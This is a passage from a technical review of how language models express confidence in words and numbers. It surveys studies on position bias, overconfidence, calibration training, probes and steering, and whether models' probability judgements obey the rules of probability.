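A model choosing from a list of options can favour certain positions in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six models grade texts on a five-point scale and listed the grades in ten orders, with each grade appearing equally often in each position. A model with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS 20B chose the first position 28% of the time and the last 17%. Gemma 3 27B chose the first 12% of the time and the last 31%. GPT-OSS 120B chose each about 20% of the time.

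The bias was usually weakest with three or five options and strongest with two or nine. When the models graded several replies to the same prompt, changing the order of the grades changed which reply ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts.

Models show similar effects in opinion surveys. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of the answer options shifted models' average answers by about a fifth of the scale, towards the options listed last. *QSTN* (2025) cites earlier tests in which all nine models favoured the last option. Llama 3.1 8B chose one answer more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first.

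The effect of option order can be much smaller. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the first-listed option gained only 2.1 percentage points on average. Models gave the same answer in all 33 runs for 82.7% of question-model pairs, even though 12 of those runs reversed the options. GPT-5 mini was an exception, shifting 23 points towards the last option in yes-or-no questions. Researchers can't predict the size or direction of the bias from the list of options alone, so they have to test the model they are using.

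The numbers attached to the options can also matter. Besides having the seven models grade texts twice, Kim and colleagues reversed the labels so that "excellent" was 1 instead of 5. They then subtracted the new grades from 6 to convert them back to the original scale. On SummEval, the converted grades matched the originals 82% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 81% for Gemma 4 31B, so the two models look equally stable.

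When the prompt stayed the same, GPT-5.4 matched its own grades 86% of the time and Gemma 98%. Reversing the labels lowered agreement by 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 17 for Gemma. Agreement fell in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and test. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends letters or Roman numerals as labels, but smaller models had trouble with the lettered list of phrases in Xia and colleagues' experiment.

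### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging repeated runs can recover some of the detail that categories hide. If a model writes "likely" (0.7) in 60% of runs and "very likely" (0.9) in 40%, the average approaches 0.78. The standard deviation is 0.10 for a single run and 0.03 for the average of ten. With greedy decoding, all ten runs would normally give 0.7, so the extra runs would add no information.

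A researcher with token probabilities can get a similar result from one call by weighting each option by its probability, as Han and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* applies this method to the first digit after "0." in a stated confidence, treating each digit as the midpoint of its range, so 8 stands for 0.85.

Repeating a prompt doesn't remove any bias from the order of its options, so it makes sense to shuffle the options between runs. Xu and colleagues compared the average of ten orders with the average of ten runs in one fixed order. Shuffling significantly improved the correlation with human grades in 8 of 12 combinations of model and test, by up to 0.083, and never significantly reduced it. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain and five gave about 85%. Random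 orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones.

These tests used a temperature of 0 by default, and at that setting repeated runs in a fixed order give nearly the same grade. Some of the gain from shuffling may therefore come from averaging varied answers rather than from cancelling position bias. The models were also grading texts, so the gain could be different for likelihood phrases.

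*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites psychological studies in which averaging also helped people. The average of two estimates from the same person was more accurate than one estimate, and averaging two confidence ratings helped as well. The benefit of combining different kinds of evidence from one model is less certain. Meyer and colleagues averaged each stated confidence with the share of three further answers that agreed with the original. AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Sonnet, but neither change was statistically reliable. Agreement among the answers was often misleading, because all three further answers repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight.

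## Overconfidence in what models say about their own answers

A model's confidence scores can be stable but far too high. Most models overrate their answers, especially on hard questions, although the best current models state fairly accurate confidence on some multiple-choice tests. Researchers have measured this overconfidence mainly with percentages. A model that writes "95%" after almost every answer would probably choose "almost certain" just as often from a list of phrases, but few studies have checked.

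### Frontier models on multiple-choice questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 closed models on 200 private questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. For each question, a model chose a letter and gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that the letter was right. Each model answered the whole set three times.

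The models were ranked by Brier score, which rewards honest reporting and is better when lower. If a model is right 70% of the time, its expected score is 0.21 if it always states 70% and 0.27 if it always states 95%. The baseline was someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. This person is right a quarter of the time, so the expected score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875.

The table shows nine of the models. The fourth column is the score each model would have had if its confidence in every answer had equaled its overall accuracy.

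| Model | Right | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
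| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The last five models in the table all did worse than the random guesser, but that baseline is hard to beat. A model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's probabilities were somewhat more useful than a constant confidence would have been, Gemini 2.5 Pro's were no more useful, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were clearly worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

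ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This rests on a tie. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first only before rounding, and the two models' scores varied by 0.006 and 0.012 between runs. A better illustration is that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were equally accurate, but Gemini's calibration error was twice as large.

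One volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. More reasoning may help a little, since GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort.

### Hard questions and easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, having registered their main analyses in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were right. This average gap combines overconfidence on the hard sets with underconfidence on easy ones, such as reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam.

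Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the team built the LifeEval test. Each prompt gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model estimates the age at death and states the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from government life tables. When the estimate had to be within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. With 20 years of leeway, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%.

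Psychologists have long found that people are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering one question correctly and a 90% chance on another, but its stated confidence moves only halfway from 50% towards each figure. It states 30% and 70%, which is 20 points too high on the hard question and 20 points too low on the easy one.

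Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grows as difficulty increases, and expressed it as a slope. The slope would be about 1 for a model whose confidence never changed and 0 for a model that adjusted its confidence fully to the difficulty.

| Model | Stated confidence | Actual probability | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
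| Average of five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |
| Average of six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.73 |

The reasoning models did much better. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. Another model, used as a judge, labeled about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 as clearly using the tables' values, and half of those from OpenAI's o3. It applied that label to almost none of the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but both were still better calibrated than any of the chat models.

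The advantage didn't carry over to every task. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both stated about 81% confidence, but o3 was right 97% of the time and Sonnet 3.7 was right 42% of the time. In another test, the prompt presented prepared answers as the model's own, and about half of them were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average confidence of 96%, which fits the tendency of models to state high confidence in answers presented as their own.

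The gap is much larger in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% on the 87 conjectures that counted, and it settled nine of them (10.3%). It made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they are not directly comparable with confidence in a finished answer. The selection also guarantees some overconfidence, because a model that keeps only the problems it rates highly will keep many that it has overrated.

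The ranking was still useful. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but this figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes.

### When nearly every answer gets the top rating

Small models often give almost every answer the same confidence rating, which is harder to correct than overrating every answer by the same amount. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven such models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95% or higher. Two of the models never gave a rating below 50%.

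A model that expresses likelihood in phrases would be overconfident if, for example, it called 95 of its 100 answers "very likely" but only 70 of the 100 were right.

| Phrase | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 95 | 68 | 27 | 0.72 |
| Likely | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |

If the table of numbers gives these phrases 0.9 and 0.7, the expected calibration error is 0.19. Replacing the numbers with the shares in the last column reduces the error to zero on these answers. However, the 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones that the model called "very likely" still have the same score, as they would whatever number the researcher chose for that phrase. The AUROC is 0.54 before and after. The Brier score improves from 0.242 to 0.205, but giving every answer a confidence of 0.70 would have scored 0.21. Checking every answer that the model did not call "very likely"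 would find three of the 30 mistakes.

Cacioli did find a weak signal in the few answers below the ceiling, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68. When he replaced the percentages with ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right, and the other two mostly gave replies that the program couldn't read.

The wording of the instruction is a more likely cause than the phrases. The instruction was to classify confidence in "the answer above" without any reasoning, although the model had not yet answered. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a nearly identical list of phrases but avoids this confusion by using a separate prompt that shows the question and the model's earlier answer. Duan and colleagues also asked for phrases, with worked examples in the prompt, and accuracy on school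 mathematics hardly changed, even for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

So Cacioli's experiment doesn't show whether phrases would spread out a small model's ratings. Results from Duan and colleagues suggest they may not, since small Llama models used a much narrower range of phrases than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 did. A narrow range doesn't prove overconfidence, because a model could use one cautious phrase for everything, but that would produce as many ties as using one confident phrase.

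Large models can also state confidence near the top of the scale for every answer. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers and averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale, stating at least 90% confidence in 97 answers. Of those, 94.8% were right, compared with 65% of the 20 answers it rated between 80% and 89%.

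The gap for GPT-5.6-sol may be smaller than it looks. Sánchez checked the automatic grader and found that its main fault was marking right answers wrong because of their format, such as a date written differently. But all 123 answers would fall in the top group however he graded them.

### Why the numbers come out too high

One explanation for this overconfidence is that models imitate the way people write about confidence. Michael and colleagues see a sign of this in rounding, since 91.4% of the chat models' percentages on LifeEval were multiples of five, much as people's would be. But rounding doesn't explain why the percentages are too high. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 98.8% of its percentages and was slightly underconfident.

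Training after the imitation stage may also contribute to overconfidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's replies and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer replies that sound sure, the model learns to sound sure. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites earlier studies in which RLHF made stated confidence worse and trained assistants were often more overconfident than the models they started from. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, also cites evidence that reinforcement learning can damage calibration.

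Some figures in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) fit this account. Average stated confidence was between 19% and 52%, depending on the test, for the original version of Llama 3.1 8B and 88% for the version trained to follow instructions. It rose from between 59% and 67% to 88% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but showed no clear rise for Mistral 7B. Training to follow instructions involves several steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether human preferences caused the rise.

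A model's internal state may also contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect. Each step of a model's computation produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can predict a property of the model by fitting a probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights define a direction in the space of possible internal states. Miao and Ungar ran each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right, then fitted one probe to predict this accuracy and another to predict the stated confidence.

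Both probes worked. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though it read the model's internal state before the model had written anything. But the two probes' directions were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Comparing ten directions of each kind instead of one gave nearly the same result as comparing random directions.

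The directions for high confidence and high accuracy were partly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26, when the model only had to rate its chances. The similarity fell as low as −0.63 when the model also had to solve the problem in the same reply. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the drop. The combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they read the internal state before the model had written any reasoning.

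They then used the two directions to correct the stated confidence. The accuracy probe supplied a target for each question. While the model was writing its confidence, they added a multiple of the confidence direction to its internal state, choosing the multiple to bring the stated number close to the target. On a set of mathematics problems, this steering reduced calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

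This shows that the stated number is easy to change, but the result has limited practical use because a researcher who can run the accuracy probe already has a good estimate and doesn't need the model to write it out. The probe was also trained on questions with known answers, so its success shows that the information can be extracted from the model, but doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

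*Wired for Overconfidence* similarly reports that a small group of components inside a model raises its stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct, and that adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. The ADVICE study by Seo and colleagues (2025), cited in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, traced overconfidence partly to models stating a confidence that doesn't depend on the answer they have just given. That would help explain why models express high confidence in any answer placed in their own turn.

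### Training a model to report its confidence

If the information is there, training might connect it to the words. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tuned three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with a version of the Brier score. After each answer, the program reads the probability *q*ᵢ that the model gives to every possible percentage *i* from 0 to 100, and computes a loss:

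loss = the sum, over all *i*, of *q*ᵢ(*y* − *i*/100)²

Here *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the model puts 0.7 on "90" and 0.3 on "50". The loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.08 if the answer is right, and 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.64 if it is wrong. If the model gets 60% of a large set of questions right, the loss over that set is smallest when all the probability is on "60". The method therefore needs only answers marked right or wrong, and nobody has to choose the correct confidence for each answer in advance.

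Li and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. They then tested it on new questions from that set and on four other sets. They also asked the trained models to state their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", although the training had used only percentages. The table gives averages over the five sets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC with words before | AUROC with words after |
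|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.651 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 | 0.552 | 0.629 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.519 | 0.664 |

Almost all of the improvement in ranking carried over to the words. This is the best evidence that a model trained on percentages also gets better at choosing phrases. It concerns only the order of the answers, because the three words had no assigned numbers and calibration error could not be calculated. A longer list of phrases would be a harder test. Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama to express its uncertainty in its own words and had GPT-4o turn those words into percentages. The calibration error was 0.148, down from 0.191 before training.

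Calibration improved unevenly. Qwen's error on school mathematics barely changed, from 0.131 to 0.130, and its error on HotpotQA itself was still 0.421.

Li and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-4o, whose weights they couldn't change, by training Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Llama's ratings had a calibration error of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own, and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.595. The improvement came from using Llama's ratings in place of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o itself remained as overconfident as before.

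A later experiment shows how easily such training can fail. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how reliably it could answer a question. He had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and counted the right answers. The count set the confidence the model was trained to state, from 5% for none right to 95% for all ten. Following his preregistered plan, he kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on false statements.

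The training lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and the share of trivia questions the model got right from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under its registered rules, the project should have stopped there. The filter caused the decline by removing nearly every example of low confidence. Most of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target of 95%, which a model can meet by always writing "95%".

Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter, a step he had not planned in advance. AUROC rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 when he shuffled the targets so that they no longer matched the questions, so the model had learned something real from them. But the model now gave only two ratings. It rated about half of its answers 5%, of which 22% were right, and the other half 95%, of which 77% were right. Its ratings were still about as inaccurate as after the failed attempt. They are much better at flagging doubtful answers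 but are still poor probabilities, and a choice between two phrases would carry the same information.

### What a user of a closed API can do

Steering, probes and fine-tuning with ConfTuner's loss all require access to the model's weights or internal state. For someone who only receives text, a good first step is to check whether the ratings vary. Asking the model a hundred questions with known answers is enough to show whether it gives the top phrase for 95 of them. Cacioli rejects a model's confidence ratings outright if they take fewer than three different values, or if more than 95% of them fall on the same side of 50%.

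If the ratings do vary, setting the number for each phrase to the model's accuracy when it uses that phrase can correct general overconfidence. Because of the hard-easy effect, numbers fitted to easy questions will be too high for hard ones. Asking about the answer in a new conversation also helps, and researchers have tested this with phrases, though mostly on open models.

If nearly all the ratings are the same, the user needs a different signal, and the obvious one is agreement among repeated answers. Agreement can mislead, because a model may repeat the same mistake ten times. Cacioli's experiment tested a different measure, the number of right answers in ten runs. That count separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but it requires the answer key, so the figure doesn't show how well agreement would work for a user.

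A user can also switch to a model that has done well on a test of confidence, or allow more reasoning. The evidence for both comes from tests that used percentages, so applying it to phrases is an inference. Li and colleagues trained a small open model to rate the closed model's answers, also using percentages. This takes more work, though they needed only 2,000 marked questions and four minutes on four graphics processors.

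The easiest option is to improve the prompt. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes a prompt that lists 17 phrases with a value for each, such as 0.92 for "almost certain" and 0.21 for "unlikely", and instructs the model to use the phrase that matches its confidence. This tells the model what the phrases mean, but it can't distinguish between two answers that the model would rate the same.

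## Whether the judgements obey the rules of probability

A model can also contradict itself from one question to the next. It might call rain tomorrow "likely" and, in a separate call, say the same of a dry day. Each answer looks reasonable alone, but if "likely" counts as 0.7, the two probabilities add up to 1.4. Three rules cover most contradictions of this kind:

- The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1.
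- If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities add up to 1.
- Two events together are never more probable than either one alone.

Judgements are coherent if they obey these rules and the others that follow from them. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the correct answers, so they can check it even for forecasts whose outcomes are years away.

### Why phrases chosen one at a time break the rules

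When a program asks about each outcome in a separate call, the model can't see its earlier answers, so nothing makes its answers consistent. Using a short list of phrases adds another error. Suppose a model correctly judges that three outcomes each have a one-in-three chance, but must choose from six phrases worth 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The closest value is 0.4, so the three add up to 1.2 instead of 1. With the human values that Duan and colleagues compiled, the closest phrase is "somewhat unlikely" at 0.31, and the total is 0.93.

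Rounding to the nearest phrase can't break the rule that two events together are never more likely than either one alone. If the model's estimate for "rain and wind" is below its estimate for "rain", the phrase for the pair will be the same or lower. A higher phrase for the pair therefore means that the model's estimates conflict or that its answers vary between calls. But a tie can hide a contradiction, since a model that calls both "likely" might estimate 0.66 for rain and 0.74 for rain and wind.

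### What normalisation hides

Normalised scores always add up to 1, however bad the original scores were. If a model calls each of three supposedly exhaustive outcomes "likely" (0.7), the scores add up to 2.1 and normalise to one third each. If it calls each of them "very unlikely" (0.1), the scores add up to 0.3 and also normalise to one third each. In the second case, the model may be assigning probability to an outcome that isn't on the list, but a reader can't tell this from the normalised scores. Recording the total before dividing is easy and keeps this information.

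The result also depends on how many alternatives an outcome has. Suppose a model rates it "very likely" (0.9) that a flight will be on time and "very unlikely" (0.1) that it won't. The normalised chance of being on time is 0.90. If the program splits the alternative into a short delay, a long delay, a diversion and a cancellation, and the model rates each one "very unlikely", the chance falls to 0.9/1.3, or 0.69, even though there is no new information about the flight. With nine such alternatives it would be 0.50.

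A coherent forecaster would divide the original 0.1 among the four cases, giving them 0.025 each on average. If the lowest phrase on the list counts as 0.1, no answer can be that low.

### When the total needn't be 1

Thought-tracing also normalises scores, but its scores are for how likely the same action is under different hypotheses, so they need not sum to 1. If Priya always opens the fridge when she enters the kitchen, this action is "very likely" whatever she believes about the milk. Four hypotheses about her belief could each score 0.9, for a total of 3.6, without breaking the rules of probability.

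Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis *h* after the action:

P(*h*, given the action) = P(*h*) × P(action, given *h*) / the sum of the same product over all hypotheses

If the hypotheses start with equal probabilities, P(*h*) cancels out and leaves each score divided by the total, so normalising is correct here. Splitting a hypothesis still changes the answer, because it changes the starting probabilities. If "the milk is somewhere else" becomes four specific places and all five hypotheses start with equal probabilities, the fridge starts at 1/5 instead of 1/2. Starting the fridge at 1/2 and each of the other places at 1/8 keeps the answer at 0.90.

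DeLLMa's phrases describe outcomes that can't happen together, so their probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 1. GPT-4 called continued drought "very likely" and mild improvement "somewhat likely". Using the values people give these phrases, those two outcomes add up to 1.44, even without the third. Either GPT-4's phrases were wrong or it used them differently from people. Normalising hides the excess without showing which explanation is right.

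### Negations and longer lists

Most tests of whether models' probabilities add up correctly have used numbers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. The models gave separate probabilities for each event and for combinations of the two. Zhu and Griffiths then put the answers into expressions that should equal zero, such as:

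P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

The models' results deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's. Deviations were larger when an expression added more terms than it subtracted, as this one does. Larger models deviated less, but no model was fully coherent.

One explanation is that each judgement is pulled towards 0.5. In the theory that Zhu and Griffiths favour, someone whose underlying probability is *θ* gives this answer on average:

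answer = (*Nθ* + *β*)/(*N* + 2*β*)

*N* is the number of imagined cases behind the judgement, and *β* sets the strength of the pull. With *N* = 8 and *β* = 1, an underlying probability *θ* produces an answer of 0.8*θ* + 0.1. Underlying probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 for the three terms above become 0.42, 0.26 and 0.58, so the expression equals 0.10 instead of zero. A rival theory based on random noise fits the models' answers about as well.

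With this pull, the probabilities of an event and its negation still add up to 1, because one rises as much as the other falls. The probabilities of three exhaustive outcomes add up to 1.1, and those of ten add up to 1.8. A model can therefore pass the negation test and still be unreliable on longer lists.

GPT-5 passes the negation test almost perfectly. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) had it estimate who would win various US states in the 2020 presidential election, using the profiles of 553 people who had answered the same questions before the vote. The people broke the negation rule much more. GPT-5 sometimes rated two results together as more likely than one of them alone. People sometimes rated the pair as more likely than each of the two results, which GPT-5 never did. OpenAI trained GPT-5 long after the election,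 which may have made consistent answers easier.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested both negations and sets of three labels. Exactly one label applied to each of their 160 items. For example, a statement could follow from a text, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked the models separately whether it applied and whether it did not. They compared Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8 27B, whose weights are public and whose reasoning they turned off.

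| Source of the probability | Average error for a label and its negation | Average total for the three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, token probability | 0.293 | 0.71 |

Token probabilities were the least coherent. In 196 of 480 pairs, Qwen's token probabilities favoured "no" both for a label and for its negation. Researchers with access to token probabilities therefore can't assume that these are more coherent than the likelihoods the model writes. Jev's answers seem to show the pull towards 0.5, averaging 0.38 instead of 0.33 for single labels and 0.62 instead of 0.67 for "either of the other two".

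Totals can be much further from 1 when a model rates its own answers. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and rate the answers. The total confidence in the different answers to a question differed from 1 by an average of 5.06 with stated probabilities and 4.13 with P(True). With both methods, almost all the ratings were near 0 or 1.

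### Combining events

Extreme ratings can also make a model look coherent. A model that gives every claim 100% never rates two claims together as more likely than one of them alone. Matta and colleagues compared a model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, after supplying the answer to the first. Confidence on the whole question should never exceed confidence on the second step. It did for 4.9% of questions with stated probabilities and 31% with sampled frequency, whose values spread over the whole scale. But sampled frequency measures how consistently a model answers, so some of the 31% may not reflect contradictory beliefs.

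*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) tested whether models could combine probabilities expressed in words. The problems attached probability phrases to facts and joined the facts with "and", "or" and "either but not both". A logic program computed the probability of a conclusion, and the model had to score the conclusion higher with the phrase that matched this probability than with one at least 40 percentage points off. On the simpler problems, GPT-2 was right 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing, and RoBERTa 63.4%. Two researchers averaged 97%. After training on such problems, RoBERTa reached 97.8%, and 81.6% on harder ones it had not trained on. These models are about a thousandth the size of GPT-OSS 120B, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

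In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 newer models yes-or-no questions about what follows from "probably" and similar words. For example, if two people will each probably come to a party, it doesn't follow that both probably will, since two independent 60% chances give only a 36% chance of both. But if it's probable that both will come, it does follow that each one probably will.

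| Model | Rejected "probably both" (two people, one event) | Rejected "probably both" (one person, two activities) | Accepted "probably" for the first person | Accepted "probably" for the second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 100% | 82% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 95% | 94% | 23% | 66% |
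| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 4% | 90% | 98% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Aya's perfect scores in the last two columns mean little, because it answered "yes" to everything here. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model by its accuracy on questions where "yes" was right or on questions where "no" was right, whichever was lower. Only nine models scored above 50% over the whole test. Negated questions such as "Does it not follow that…?" were awkward, but leaving them out raised that number only to ten. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level where they could, so the same models might do better in normal use.

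Wording also affects numerical judgements. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev on a version of a famous psychology problem in which people rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original wording and wrongly in all 500 runs of an edited one. It gave the right answer a probability of about 90% with the original wording and under 3% with the edited one. Jev may have learned the answer to the well-known problem without learning the rule of probability behind it.

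Other models rarely break this rule. In *OptimismBench* (2026), the violation rate on 50 English items was 0% for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large.

### Contradiction or instability

Two answers can conflict just because the model's estimates change with the wording. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) checked forecasts against ten rules, using questions from prediction markets and news articles. They counted a conflict as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. The table shows the failure rates of OpenAI's o1-mini on four of the rules.

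| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 23% |
| P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

Rewording a question caused about as many failures as negating it. Much of o1-mini's trouble with negation could therefore be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

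*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separated the two causes by asking questions in three wordings, and tested seven models on the law of total probability. Suppose a model puts the chance that a news source is careful at 60%, and the chance that the source's report is true at 90% if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. The overall chance that the report is true should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. If the model gives 80% when asked for that chance directly, its answers are inconsistent by 6 points.

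GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both averaged 0.26 on the log-odds scale, or about 6 points near 50%. GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging over several wordings would reduce them. More of Gemini's gaps persisted in all three wordings, and averaging can't remove those. Models that wrote more reasoning were not more coherent. Nearly all the models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all the possibilities added up to 1.

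### Repairing a set of judgements

Asking about all the outcomes in one prompt can make a model's probabilities much more coherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, had models forecast the next day's return on a stock. They divided returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, such as a return in either of the middle two. When GPT-OSS 120B answered all 14 questions together, its incoherence almost disappeared. Pairing each event with its negation also reduced incoherence, but pairing less closely related events increased it. Averaging repeated answers helped little, because 95% of the answers were the same in all five runs.

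Asking for several judgements in one prompt doesn't guarantee that they will be coherent. Jev was no more coherent when Li and colleagues sent all ten questions about an item in one request. GPT-4's climate forecast for DeLLMa also came from a single prompt. A researcher can ask for percentages that add up to 100 if the outcomes are exhaustive.

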